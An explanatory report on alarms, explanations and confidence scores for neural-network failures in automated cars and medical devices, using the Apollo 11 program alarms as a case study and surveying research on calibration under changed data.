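# Alarms and explanations for deep learning failures in cars and medical devices

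## What are failures, alarms and explanations in systems that use deep learning?

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers until the function gives the right answers on a big collection of examples. Cars use neural networks to find pedestrians and lane markings. Medical devices use them to read scans, monitor heart rhythms and track surgical instruments. When one of these systems fails, a person, called the operator, usually has to respond. The operator may be a driver, a worker monitoring remotely, a nurse or a surgeon. Whether anyone gets hurt can depend on what the operator learns about the failure and how soon.

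### From pixels to scores

Older image-recognition programs looked for features that programmers had picked by hand, such as edges and corners, whereas a neural network learns its features from examples. This change cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 26 percent to less than 3 percent, according to the US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

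A computer stores a camera image as a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by adjustable numbers called parameters and adds up the products. It typically sets any negative sum to zero, then passes the results to the next layer, which does much the same. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a popular image network, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture.

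The last layer produces one raw number for each possible answer. Suppose the answers are pedestrian, bicycle and other, and an image produces the numbers 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. A final step, the softmax function, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each number and divides each result by the sum of the three results.

| Answer | Raw number | e to that power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
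| Bicycle | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Other | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

The scores always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In this invented case the output is "pedestrian", with a confidence score of 0.66. That score can be read as a 66 percent chance that a pedestrian is there only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often its outputs are right, and the softmax step does not ensure this.

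A network with 50 million parameters has too many to set by hand, so a training program adjusts them. The program runs an example through the network, compares the scores with the answer that a person attached to the example, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the mismatch. It then repeats this with more examples. What the network later does on a road or a hospital ward depends on these examples, called the training data, so their source matters. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has pointed out that companies often collect training data as a by-product of ordinary business, away from the setting in which the system will run (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

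An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data. Frueh gives the example of a self-driving car that meets an animal or a means of transport that was absent from its training data. The softmax step still returns three numbers that add up to 1, as it always does. Even the category "other" gives limited protection, because the network learned it from examples too, and a strange object may resemble the pedestrians in the training data more than those examples. In medicine, the difference from the training data can be much harder to spot. The National Academies cite networks that lost accuracy when researchers moved them from one make of MRI scanner to another, and systems for pneumonia and retinal disease that did poorly on data from other hospitals.

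Engineers cannot find such weak spots in advance just by inspecting the parameters. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say this is because the software's behaviour emerges from experiment on a limited set of examples and its inner workings stay opaque. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study, told Frueh's audience that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems want about one error in a billion. Anyone who puts a network into a car or an operating room should therefore plan for it to be wrong sometimes.

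### From the camera to the brakes

In an automated car, the image network is one of several components that work in sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a speed. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. This requires some physics and, as the National Academies note, some information about social conventions, because pedestrians at a crossing behave differently from pedestrians at a bus stop. Planning software computes a path and speed for the car, and a controller steers, accelerates or brakes to follow them.

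A wrong label from the perception stage becomes dangerous at the planning stage, when the software uses it to compute the car's own motion. The label matters because the software relies on it to predict how an object will move. A vehicle usually continues along its lane, but a person pushing a bicycle may be crossing it. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies, the perception system kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the car began to brake late as a result.

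Who could step in depends on the level of automation, a scale that the engineering association SAE International maintains. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road-safety agency, puts the levels in plain terms:

- **Level 2:** the system steers, accelerates and brakes continuously, while the driver stays fully responsible and has to monitor the road.
- **Level 3:** the system handles all of the driving, while the driver stays available to take over on request.
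- **Level 4:** the system does all of the driving within a limited service area and needs no human driver there.

The operator of a Level 2 car must therefore notice a failure unaided if no alarm comes. At Level 3, the operator may have looked away and relies on the takeover request, the alarm that asks the driver to resume driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes a Level 3 system as one that issues this request early enough for the person to respond appropriately, but it does not require a particular number of seconds.

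A Level 4 car carries passengers but usually has no operator on board. If the system cannot go on, it switches to a fallback, a simpler safe behaviour such as pulling over and stopping. SAE International distinguishes an alert from a request to intervene. A Level 4 car may alert the person in the driver's seat that the motorway is about to end, but this is not a request to intervene, because the car will bring itself to a safe stop even if the person sleeps through the alert. When a driverless car does get human help, a remote operator sends it advice or information.

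All of this is on the road or was recently. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, reviewed a system labelled "Level 2++". SAE International rejects such in-between labels because they blur who is responsible for what, and for the driver a Level 2++ car is a Level 2 car. Level 3 depends most on an alarm to the driver. Mercedes and BMW have stepped back from it for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade report from November 2026. Driverless taxis are expanding. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, notes a new fully driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip and growing fleets on three continents.

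### Devices that detect, predict and guide

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had 1,614 devices on its list of AI-enabled products in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Most are for radiology, but the technology is spreading in cardiology and neurology, according to MedTech Dive.

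Some of these devices detect a condition that is already present. Software may mark a suspicious patch on a chest X-ray, or a bedside monitor may detect a dangerous heart rhythm. The operator is the radiologist reading the X-ray, who has minutes to think, or the nurse near the bed, who has far less time.

Other devices use a network to predict events. For example, a network can use a patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, some hours before it is obvious. The operator is the nurse or physician in charge of the ward. A prediction is hard to check when it is made, because the event has not happened yet and good treatment may prevent it.

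Devices that guide an instrument leave the least time to react, because the operator is a surgeon who is already moving the instrument. A surgical navigation system tracks the instrument relative to the patient's anatomy and marks the position of its tip on images of the patient. Medtronic's *Indications, Safety, and Warnings* describes this for operations on the ear, nose and throat. Neural networks can help by identifying organs in the images or by tracking the instruments.

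### Failures, silent and otherwise

A failure is a system output or action that is wrong in a way that can cause harm, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian or a scan-reading system classifying a tumour as healthy tissue. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the more detailed vocabulary of dependability engineering, in which a *fault* is the cause (say, too few night-time images in the training data), an *error* is a wrong value inside the system (the label "other" on a pedestrian), and a *failure* is the departure from expected behaviour that follows if nothing catches the error. They also distinguish safe failures, such as a faulty train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones.

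In a car, several stages of software lie between a wrong label and the brakes, and any of them might catch the error before it becomes a failure. Many medical devices only give advice, and their output goes straight to a clinician. A wrong output from such a device is already a failure, and the clinician is the last check.

A silent failure is one that the system does not signal. One example involves the TruDi Navigation System, which Acclarent sold for sinus surgery. In a recall notice, the FDA describes a mismatch between the actual position of the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, and its position on the screen. The possible results include leaking cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. A surgeon cannot tell from the marker's appearance that it is in the wrong place. The FDA attributed the mismatch to software, but it may not have involved the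 AI features that Acclarent had announced for TruDi in 2021.

It is unclear whether those features made the device more dangerous. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them in cases where TruDi allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Reuters found that the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before Acclarent added AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. Such reports may be incomplete and do not establish causes. The later period is also longer, and surgeons may have used the device more often.

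In 2017, before the AI features were added, the FDA advised surgeons to check the accuracy of navigation systems repeatedly during an operation by touching an easily identified landmark and comparing the real position of the tip with the one on the display. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2017) passed the advice on. The advice is sound, but it relies entirely on the operator to find a silent failure, and the operator has to suspect one before there is any sign of it.

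### What makes a signal an alarm

An alarm is a signal that calls for a response from the operator within a limited time. The definition used in process industries such as oil and chemicals, explained in exida's *Alarm Management*, also requires the signal to go to the operator, rather than an engineer or a manager, and to indicate something abnormal. For example, a light showing that a pump has stopped is not an alarm if pumps stop in normal operation.

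For medical equipment, the IEC (2020), an international standards body, separates alarms from advisories. A notice that a normal laboratory result has arrived is an advisory, while a notice of a result that demands immediate clinical action is an alarm. The IEC ties an alarm's priority to the time available to respond, and Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2* reserves the "immediate" category for problems likely to injure or kill the patient within seconds to several minutes, such as a heart that has stopped beating.

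By this test, much of what a network displays on a screen is status information. A green icon for active lane-keeping and the label "pedestrian, 0.66" are both examples, because neither requires anyone to act by a particular time. A takeover request with a chime and a flashing steering wheel, however, is an alarm.

An alarm can be about the world or about the system itself. A heart monitor's alarm for a dangerous rhythm is about the patient, whereas a "sensor disconnected" alarm is about the equipment. An alarm about a neural network's failure is of the second kind, and it usually needs a separate program, also called a monitor, that assesses whether the network's output is reliable.

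Both kinds can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong. For example, a heart monitor may sound because a restless patient shakes an electrode, or a car may alert the driver to take over because of a harmless shadow. A missed failure is a failure for which a monitor raises no alarm. For example, a program might check camera images for blur and darkness. It would raise no alarm for a sharp, bright image, even if the network labeled the pedestrian in it "other" and the car drove on.

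### Explanations

An explanation is a statement or display of what happened, why it happened or what follows from it. The message "Front camera blocked by dirt, car is pulling over" covers all three. A coloured overlay on an X-ray, marking the region that most influenced the score, covers only the why. An alarm may include an explanation or be just a chime, and many explanations come without an alarm, such as an engineer's account of a crash months later.

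Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations by their *interpretability* and *completeness*. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the explanation, and completeness is how accurately it describes the workings of the system, so that someone could anticipate its behaviour in further situations. It is hard for an explanation to do well on both. A printout of every parameter and operation in ResNet would be perfectly complete but useless to a driver or surgeon. A short sentence is easy to understand but may leave out most of what produced the output. Gilpin and colleagues also warn against testing explanations only by asking people what they think of them. People prefer simple descriptions, so such tests can favour persuasive systems over transparent ones.

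An operator with little time needs an alarm that helps them respond correctly. According to the guidance to the medical alarm standard, in Har-El's *A.1 General guidance*, an alarm system should make the operator more likely to detect the condition and respond appropriately than they would be without it. In US aviation law, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) requires an alert to give the flight crew the information they need to identify the condition and determine the appropriate action, if any. Engineers had enough information to do both in 1969, when the Apollo 11 onboard computer showed a four-digit alarm and they judged within seconds that the landing could go on. A driver who reads "pedestrian, 0.66" isn't told what to do, and a surgeon with a misplaced marker on the screen isn't alerted that anything is wrong.

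## Why could the Apollo 11 engineers act on their computer's alarms?

On 20 July 1969, a little over five minutes into the final descent to the Moon, a warning light came on in front of Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, and their guidance computer displayed the number 1202. Neither astronaut knew what it meant. Mission control in Houston told them to carry on, and they landed about seven minutes later. The number held very little information. The engineers could act on it because of how the computer behaved when it ran short of time and work they had done two weeks before.

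### How the computer ran out of room

Engineers at MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory wrote the software for the lunar module, the craft that took the two men down to the surface. One of the engineers, Don Eyles, programmed the landing. In *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, Eyles (2004) explains that the software split its work into jobs, each with a priority. A scheduling program called the Executive always ran the job with the highest priority and suspended any less urgent job in progress.

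The Executive gave each job a core set, a block of 12 memory locations, to hold its half-finished results if it was suspended. The core set became free again only when the job finished. Jobs that did vector and matrix arithmetic also got a VAC (vector accumulator) area with another 43 locations. The computer had eight core sets and five VAC areas, so at most eight jobs could be open at once, and at most five of those could do this kind of arithmetic.

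SERVICER was by far the longest job during the landing. Every two seconds, a clock triggered a reading of the accelerometers and a request for a new SERVICER job. The job worked out where the craft was and how fast it was moving, then what it should do next, then the commands to the engine and autopilot, and finally the figures for the display. Because it was so long, the programmers gave it a low priority and let shorter jobs interrupt it. Normally it still finished within two seconds.

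On Apollo 11 another piece of equipment was using up computing time. The lunar module had a rendezvous radar for finding the command module again after take-off from the Moon. The crew's procedures called for the radar to be on during the landing, so that it would be warm if they had to abort. With the radar's switch in the position that the checklist specified, the circuits that measured the antenna's angles ran on a voltage that matched the computer's reference signal in frequency but not in phase. The interface between them could not settle on an angle, and it sent the computer a nearly constant stream of pulses, up to 6,400 a second for each of two angles. Every pulse took up one memory cycle of 11.72 microseconds. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a memo that the software's project director George Cherry sent to NASA two weeks after the landing,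 gives the sum:

2 × 6,400 pulses per second × 11.72 microseconds = 0.15 seconds lost in every second

That is 15 percent of the computer's time. Grumman, which built the lunar module, later found in tests that the pulses would not always arrive at the maximum rate, and it put the greatest possible loss at 13.36 percent. Eyles considers this the best estimate.

The programmers had left some slack for a loss of this kind without knowing what might cause one. The margin was more than 15 percent early in the descent. It fell to perhaps 13 percent when the landing radar, a different instrument, picked up the surface, and to 10 percent or less when Aldrin called up a display that compared the radar's altitude with the computer's. With a loss of about 13 percent, SERVICER was still unfinished when the clock requested the next copy. The old copy kept its core set and VAC area while the new copy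 took another of each. After this had happened a few times, no space remained for the next request. The Executive then called a routine named BAILOUT, with code 1202 if the core sets had run out and code 1201 if the VAC areas had.

### What a restart kept and what it dropped

BAILOUT restarted the software, which was designed to survive this even in the middle of a landing. About a year earlier, the programmers had been asked to make sure it could be turned off and on again during any vital manoeuvre, mainly out of concern about hardware trouble such as a flicker in the power supply. They added restart protection, which relied on waypoints in the code.

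Eyles gives the example of a program that has to add 1 to a number X. If it does this in a single step and a restart then sends it back to the beginning, it adds 1 twice. The programmers instead had it calculate NEW_X = X + 1, register a waypoint, and only then set X equal to NEW_X. A restart before the waypoint repeats the sum with X unchanged, and a restart after it repeats only the last step, which gives the same result however many times it runs.

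After a restart, every protected job resumed from its last waypoint. If several copies of a job had piled up, only the newest came back. Jobs the programmers considered dispensable had no protection and disappeared. Peter Adler, another of the MIT programmers, compares this in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998) to a home computer that reboots and reopens a half-written message with all its text, although the background music may have stopped.

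In the memo, Cherry rejects simply deleting the waiting job with the lowest priority, because that job could still be crucial. For example, no job on the landing list had a lower priority than SERVICER, but the craft could not fly without it.

MIT Instrumentation Laboratory lists five alarms, timed from the ignition of the descent engine:

| Seconds after ignition | Code | Phase of the descent |
|---|---|---|
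| 316 | 1202 | Braking |
| 356 | 1202 | Braking |
| 552 | 1201 | Visibility |
| 578 | 1202 | Visibility |
| 594 | 1202 | Visibility |

In the braking phase, when the craft was losing its orbital speed, each restart temporarily fixed the problem. It cleared the unfinished copies of SERVICER and removed Aldrin's altitude display, which was not protected from restarts. After the first alarm, Aldrin called the display up again and soon got a second alarm. He noticed the connection and told Houston. According to RNZ's *Mission controller Steve Bales* (2019), an interview with the guidance officer on duty, Houston then asked the crew to leave the display off and monitored the figures for them.

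The visibility phase began at about 7,400 feet, when the craft pitched forward and the astronauts could see where they were going. The software also began doing the calculations that let Armstrong move the landing point. These calculations were essential, so a restart emptied the queue and then restored everything that had filled it. The computer had less than 10 percent of its capacity to spare, and the queue soon filled again. Three alarms came within 42 seconds. They ended when Armstrong began to steer by hand at about 650 feet, which reduced the computer's work.

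### From the back room to the cockpit

After the first alarm, Armstrong radioed, "Give us a reading on the 1202 program alarm." Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance officer, had to answer. Jack Garman of NASA and Russ Larson of MIT were monitoring the computer from a back room to help him. Garman said "go", and Larson, who later admitted he had been too scared to speak, gave a thumbs-up. Bales called "go" to Gene Kranz, the flight director, and Charlie Duke, the astronaut who spoke to the crew, relayed it to them. In collectSPACE's account, *Jack Garman, NASA engineer who 'saved' Apollo 11 from alarms, dies* (2016), Duke did so before Kranz could respond.

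According to Eyles, half a minute passed between the alarm and the answer. In one interview Bales estimated that the decision took about 10 seconds, and in another, 15 to 18 seconds. In NOVA's *Interview with Steve Bales, former NASA engineer and flight controller*, recorded in 1998, Bales explains that the alarm meant the computer had left something undone, but nothing on the console showed what. Bales checked the computer's speed and altitude figures, which were good, then its guidance commands, which were still bringing the craft down gently, and then whether the alarm was repeating. From these checks, Bales inferred that the unfinished work did not matter.

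The later decisions were easier. When the 1201 alarm appeared, Garman recognised that it meant the same for the landing as the earlier alarm and yelled "Same type!" Bales repeated it, and then Duke did.

None of them knew why the computer was overloaded. George Silver, a guidance hardware specialist at MIT who watched the landing at home on television, remembered a test of an earlier lunar module in which the radar interface had produced a flood of pulses. Engineers had documented the fault after that test but never corrected it. After colleagues in Cambridge did more analysis, Silver reached MIT's representatives in Houston on the morning of 21 July, less than an hour before the astronauts were due to take off from the Moon. Cherry wrote in the memo that some people knew about the radar interface and many knew what a 15 percent loss of time would do to the landing, but that these people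 "never got together on the subject".

Bales could say "go" without a diagnosis because he knew what the computer would do after the alarm and could see that the craft was still flying properly.

### The simulation that ended in a wrong abort

Fifteen days before the landing, Bales had responded wrongly to a very similar alarm in a practice landing. Hersch's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* dates the episode to 5 July 1969. Dick Koos, who ran the simulations, triggered a 1201 alarm. Garman had helped the trainers think up computer errors of this sort. Bales did not know what the code meant and called an abort with the simulated craft 10,000 feet above the surface.

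Kranz told the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project in 1999 that the team went into the debriefing confident that it had done everything right. Koos said they should have checked whether guidance and navigation still worked and whether the jets were still firing, and considered an abort only if something besides the alarm was wrong. The team told him this was baloney, but Kranz ordered Bales to work out rules for every program alarm. Bales objected that the alarms were for checking the software and could not come up in flight, and Kranz insisted. Late that night Bales phoned Kranz to say that Koos had been right.

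There were about 40 alarms. As Bales recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *Practicing Safe Software*, most were harmless and about 10 needed judgment. For those, Garman advised the controllers in his notes to proceed "if the alarm doesn't happen too often and nothing else seems wrong". Kranz describes another kind of alarm, after which the computer would halt and wait for instructions. That meant an immediate abort unless the craft was already very close to the surface. Garman wrote the list by hand and put it under the Plexiglas of the console, as a photograph in his *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing* shows. The day after the failed simulation, the controllers spent four more hours practising with program alarms.

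Armstrong and Aldrin had never encountered the alarm in training, because they had already finished training with the team and other astronauts flew the simulated landings. During the real landing, they saw the alarm first, but the people who understood it were on Earth, connected to them by a voice link.

The MIT programmers had built these codes as debugging aids. Nobody had decided how to respond to a 1202 alarm until July 1969, when the notes listed a response.

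### Five conditions for acting on an alarm

Five things made it possible for Bales to respond correctly:

1. The alarm named a specific condition. Code 1202 meant that the core sets had run out. (Whether engineers could list a neural network's failures in the same way is much less clear.)
2. The engineers knew what would follow. At MIT they had a simulator with a button that restarted the computer, and they used to press it at random during practice landings. Once restart protection worked, the landing always continued.
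3. They had agreed on a response and its exceptions. The answer to 1202 was "go", unless it came too often or the craft left its planned trajectory.
4. They had other evidence to check. Bales could see speed, altitude and guidance commands, and could compare them with tracking from Earth and the landing radar.
5. They had rehearsed. Bales and Garman had practised with such alarms two weeks before, and had seen what a wrong response looked like.

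Some of these conditions held only loosely. Bales told NOVA that the rule was "soft", because nobody had defined how often was too often. Much of the evidence on the console also came from the computer that had raised the alarm. The tracking from Earth was more independent. Earlier in the descent, it had shown that the craft was moving towards the Moon about 13 miles an hour faster than the computer's figure, an error that the landing radar later corrected. The engine gave further reassurance by throttling down exactly on time, 70 seconds after the first alarm. That timing depended on the guidance calculations, so a badly malfunctioning computer would probably have missed it.

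The engineers also didn't fully know the consequences. After the flight, Allan Klumpp, who designed the guidance equations for the landing, found that an unfinished run of SERVICER might sometimes resume late, before a restart had cleared it, and send the autopilot an inappropriate command. He had a fix ready for Apollo 13.

Engineers needed to agree on a response to the alarms in advance, even if they understood the software. In *Landing Apollo via Cambridge*, Eyles (1989) recalls hearing the first alarm over a loudspeaker at MIT and thinking, "We have to abort." He had written the landing program and knew at once that 1202 meant an overload, but he had never considered continuing after one. Garman and Bales knew less about the code, but they had decided beforehand whether to continue after such an alarm.

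Responding also took unusually little work for such an urgent alarm. The computer had already restarted by the time anyone read the alarm number, and "go" meant that the crew should keep doing what they were doing. Nobody had to take hold of a control and work out a new course within seconds, as a driver does after a takeover request.

### Lost attention and a wrongly stopped engine

The alarms did some harm even though Houston gave the right answer. During the visibility phase, Armstrong would normally have been studying the landing site. In the debriefing that Eyles quotes, Armstrong said that the concern was instead "whether we could continue at all", and that most of the crew's attention was inside the cockpit. Armstrong's heart rate rose from 120 to 150 beats a minute. The craft was heading for the area just short of a large crater full of rocks, and Armstrong had to fly past it by hand,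 landing with about half a minute of fuel left. The craft was flying long because of the speed error, which Kranz traces to air left in the tunnel between the two spacecraft when they separated, and not because of the alarms. But without the alarms, Armstrong could have seen the rocks sooner.

Before the descent began, the computer had also given a false alarm, code 500, the code for a landing radar antenna in the wrong position. The crew found the switches set correctly, flipped them anyway, and the warning cleared.

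A worse case had occurred on 22 January 1968, during the first flight of a lunar module, the uncrewed LM-1. The descent engine was meant to fire for about 38 seconds. A small piece of SERVICER called the delta-V monitor checked whether the engine was producing enough thrust and could shut it down if not. Because an engine needs a moment to build up thrust, the monitor waited for a set time before checking. On LM-1 the wait was too short, so the monitor classed a healthy engine as failed and shut it down after a few seconds.

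The engine was slow because engineers on the ground made a late decision to open the fuel line only at the moment of ignition, which left the fuel further to travel. They suspected a leaky valve and wanted to keep propellant from entering the engine too early. Eyles writes that the programmers could easily have lengthened the wait, "but nobody told us". Kranz calls the episode a computer bug. In Eyles's view, the code did what the programmers intended but used an outdated number.

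Here the monitor acted on its own result and stopped the engine before anyone could check that result against other evidence. Ground controllers then fired the engines by remote command and achieved the flight's main objectives. They had several orbits in which to do this, whereas a crew that lost its engine on the way down to the Moon would have had seconds to respond.

### What one landing can prove

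Apollo 11 shows that a bare four-digit code can be enough for a correct and timely decision if the people who receive it have prepared for it, but one landing is too little evidence to tell how often such decisions would turn out well. Comparing the landing with the 5 July simulation is more informative. Bales, the guidance officer, faced the same class of alarm twice in 15 days. He aborted the first time and continued the second, after the notes and the extra practice. The comparison is still far from an experiment, because Koos's rebuke may have changed Bales's mind without any notes, and a real abort was dangerous, unlike a simulated one.

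The safe landing does not prove that "go" was the right decision. Bales told RNZ that there was "no certainty at all" and that both choices were risky, since an abort became more dangerous as the craft descended. Garman doubted that the landing would have been possible if the radar had taken 20 percent of the computer's time. The protections that worked were meant for other problems. The programmers had left a time margin because they feared that vibration would flood the computer with data, and they had added restart protection mainly because of the power supply.

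The engineers were also lucky in another way, which was discovered only after Apollo 12. The throttle program had to allow for the delay between a command and the engine's response. The official document gave this delay as 0.3 seconds, but Eyles had allowed for only 0.2, which looked sufficient in simulations. The manufacturer had since improved the engine, so the true delay was about 0.075 seconds, but nobody had updated the document. With an allowance of 0.2 seconds, the throttle was barely stable. Klumpp's analysis showed that with 0.3 it would have been unstable, and the engine would have swung rapidly between its lowest and highest thrust.

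Flight controllers in Houston would then have seen 1202 alarms together with an engine that was plainly not running properly. Their rule was to continue only if nothing else seemed wrong, and they would naturally have blamed the computer overload for both problems. Eyles believes an abort would have been inevitable, but has invited someone with no personal stake to recheck the mathematics.

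## Why is a network's confidence score hard to act on?

Steve Bales could act on the code 1202 because it stood for a known condition and he had a response ready. A neural network has no alarm codes, and its nearest equivalent is the confidence score. Automatic systems can make good use of this score, but it is much less useful to a driver or a nurse. Scores tend to be least accurate in unusual conditions, when failures are most likely, and even an accurate score leaves out most of what an operator needs to know.

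### How softmax produces a score

If z is the raw number that the last layer gives an answer, the softmax step can be written as a formula:

score of an answer = e^z for that answer ÷ the sum of e^z over all answers

In the earlier pedestrian example, adding 5 to all three raw numbers would change nothing, because only the differences between them count. Multiplying them does change the scores:

| Raw numbers | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Other |
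|---|---|---|---|
| Halved (1.0, 0.5, 0.05) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Original (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Doubled (4.0, 2.0, 0.2) | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Times ten (20, 10, 1) | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | under 0.00001 |

The order of the answers is the same in every row, but the top score ranges from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Training tends to move networks down this table, toward higher top scores. It reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the score for the right answer. The penalty is 0.42 for a score of 0.66 and only 0.01 for a score of 0.99. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the penalty further by scaling up the raw numbers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) suggest in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this is one reason large networks are overconfident, meaning that their scores are higher than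 the share of their outputs that are right.

### Measuring calibration

A network is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(the output is right, given that its score is p) = p

In a calibrated network, 80 percent of the outputs with a score of 0.8 should be right. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains 70 percent of the time when they announce a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration describes groups of outputs, so it doesn't settle whether any particular output is right.

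Researchers usually measure the departure from this ideal with the expected calibration error. They sort the outputs into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. Here is an invented test with 100 outputs:

| Scores | Outputs | Average score | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of outputs |
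|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 0.11, or 11 percent.

A low calibration error does not make a confidence score useful. Suppose 3 percent of a car's camera images contain a pedestrian. A program that assigned every image a 3 percent chance would have a calibration error of zero, but it would not help the car decide when to brake. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) warns about this problem.

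### From overconfidence to temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The modern network was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.53 percent, compared with 4.85 percent for the old one. Most of the networks they tested had calibration errors between 4 and 10 percent.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, is to divide all the raw numbers by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax step. The first row of the softmax table shows the effect of T = 2. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest penalty on a set of labelled examples held back from training, which takes a fraction of a second. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does too. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.53 to 1.26 percent.

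The method assumes that the network will later receive the same kind of data as the held-back examples. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when the data differ by distorting pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths. With every method they tried, calibration got worse as the distortion got stronger. Temperature scaling did well on mild distortions but badly on severe ones. Ensembles, which average the scores of several separately trained networks, did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Most methods also produced high scores when a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of something else.

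Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this problem is built into ReLU networks, a common type that sets negative sums to zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. If someone multiplies all the numbers in an input by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the raw outputs and the differences between them grow in proportion to the factor, and softmax drives the top score towards 1, as in the last row of the softmax table. This happens in almost every direction away from the training data, and dividing the raw outputs by a fixed temperature only delays it.

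The theorem does not directly apply to images, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. It matters more for inputs such as laboratory results, where a value entered in the wrong units may be many times too large. Hein and colleagues partly remedied the problem by training networks to score all classes equally on images of random noise, which also lowered the networks' confidence scores on other unfamiliar images.

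### What has changed in newer models

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that recent image networks such as ConvNeXt are underconfident rather than overconfident on familiar pictures. As they distorted the pictures, accuracy fell closer to the networks' low confidence scores, so calibration improved. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 on familiar pictures, but on the most heavily distorted ones it left EVA, another recent network, worse calibrated than it was with no correction.

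The reliability of a network's confidence score depends a great deal on its training data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a paper on calibration under changed data, reports errors above 55 percent for uncorrected networks that learned from photographs and then classified sketches. In *M-PFT* (2026), by contrast, models that link pictures with text averaged an error of 3.92 percent over four altered image collections, one of them sketches. These models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, so sketches probably differed less from their training data.

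Calibration needs to be tested separately on medical images. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, an older design, were better calibrated than newer transformers on all four of their medical image collections. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from changed scanners or hospitals. Ensembles of networks that started from large pre-trained models did best. But measures that improved calibration on changed data often worsened it on familiar data, so a hospital may have to choose between the two. It also can't simply pick the method that does best on its own images. For most of the models that *MVC-Bench* (2026) tested on retinal images, a calibration method's ranking on familiar data was little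 or no guide to its ranking on images from elsewhere.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The three detectors from the YOLO family had a calibration error of about 0.014 at night, slightly better than by day, even though a standard measure of their accuracy fell by more than half. The calibration error of DETR, which has a different design, rose from an already very poor 0.44 to 0.58.

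The YOLO figures are possible because the calibration error covers only the objects that a detector reports. One of the three, YOLO11m, found 55 percent of the pedestrians by day and 36 percent at night. (The day and night scenes came from different collections, so darkness may not explain the whole drop.) The pedestrians it missed had no box and therefore no score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) describes the general problem that detectors give no estimate of uncertainty for the areas outside their detections, so these areas are too easily taken to be safe. Adjusting the scores of the reported objects will not reveal these silent failures.

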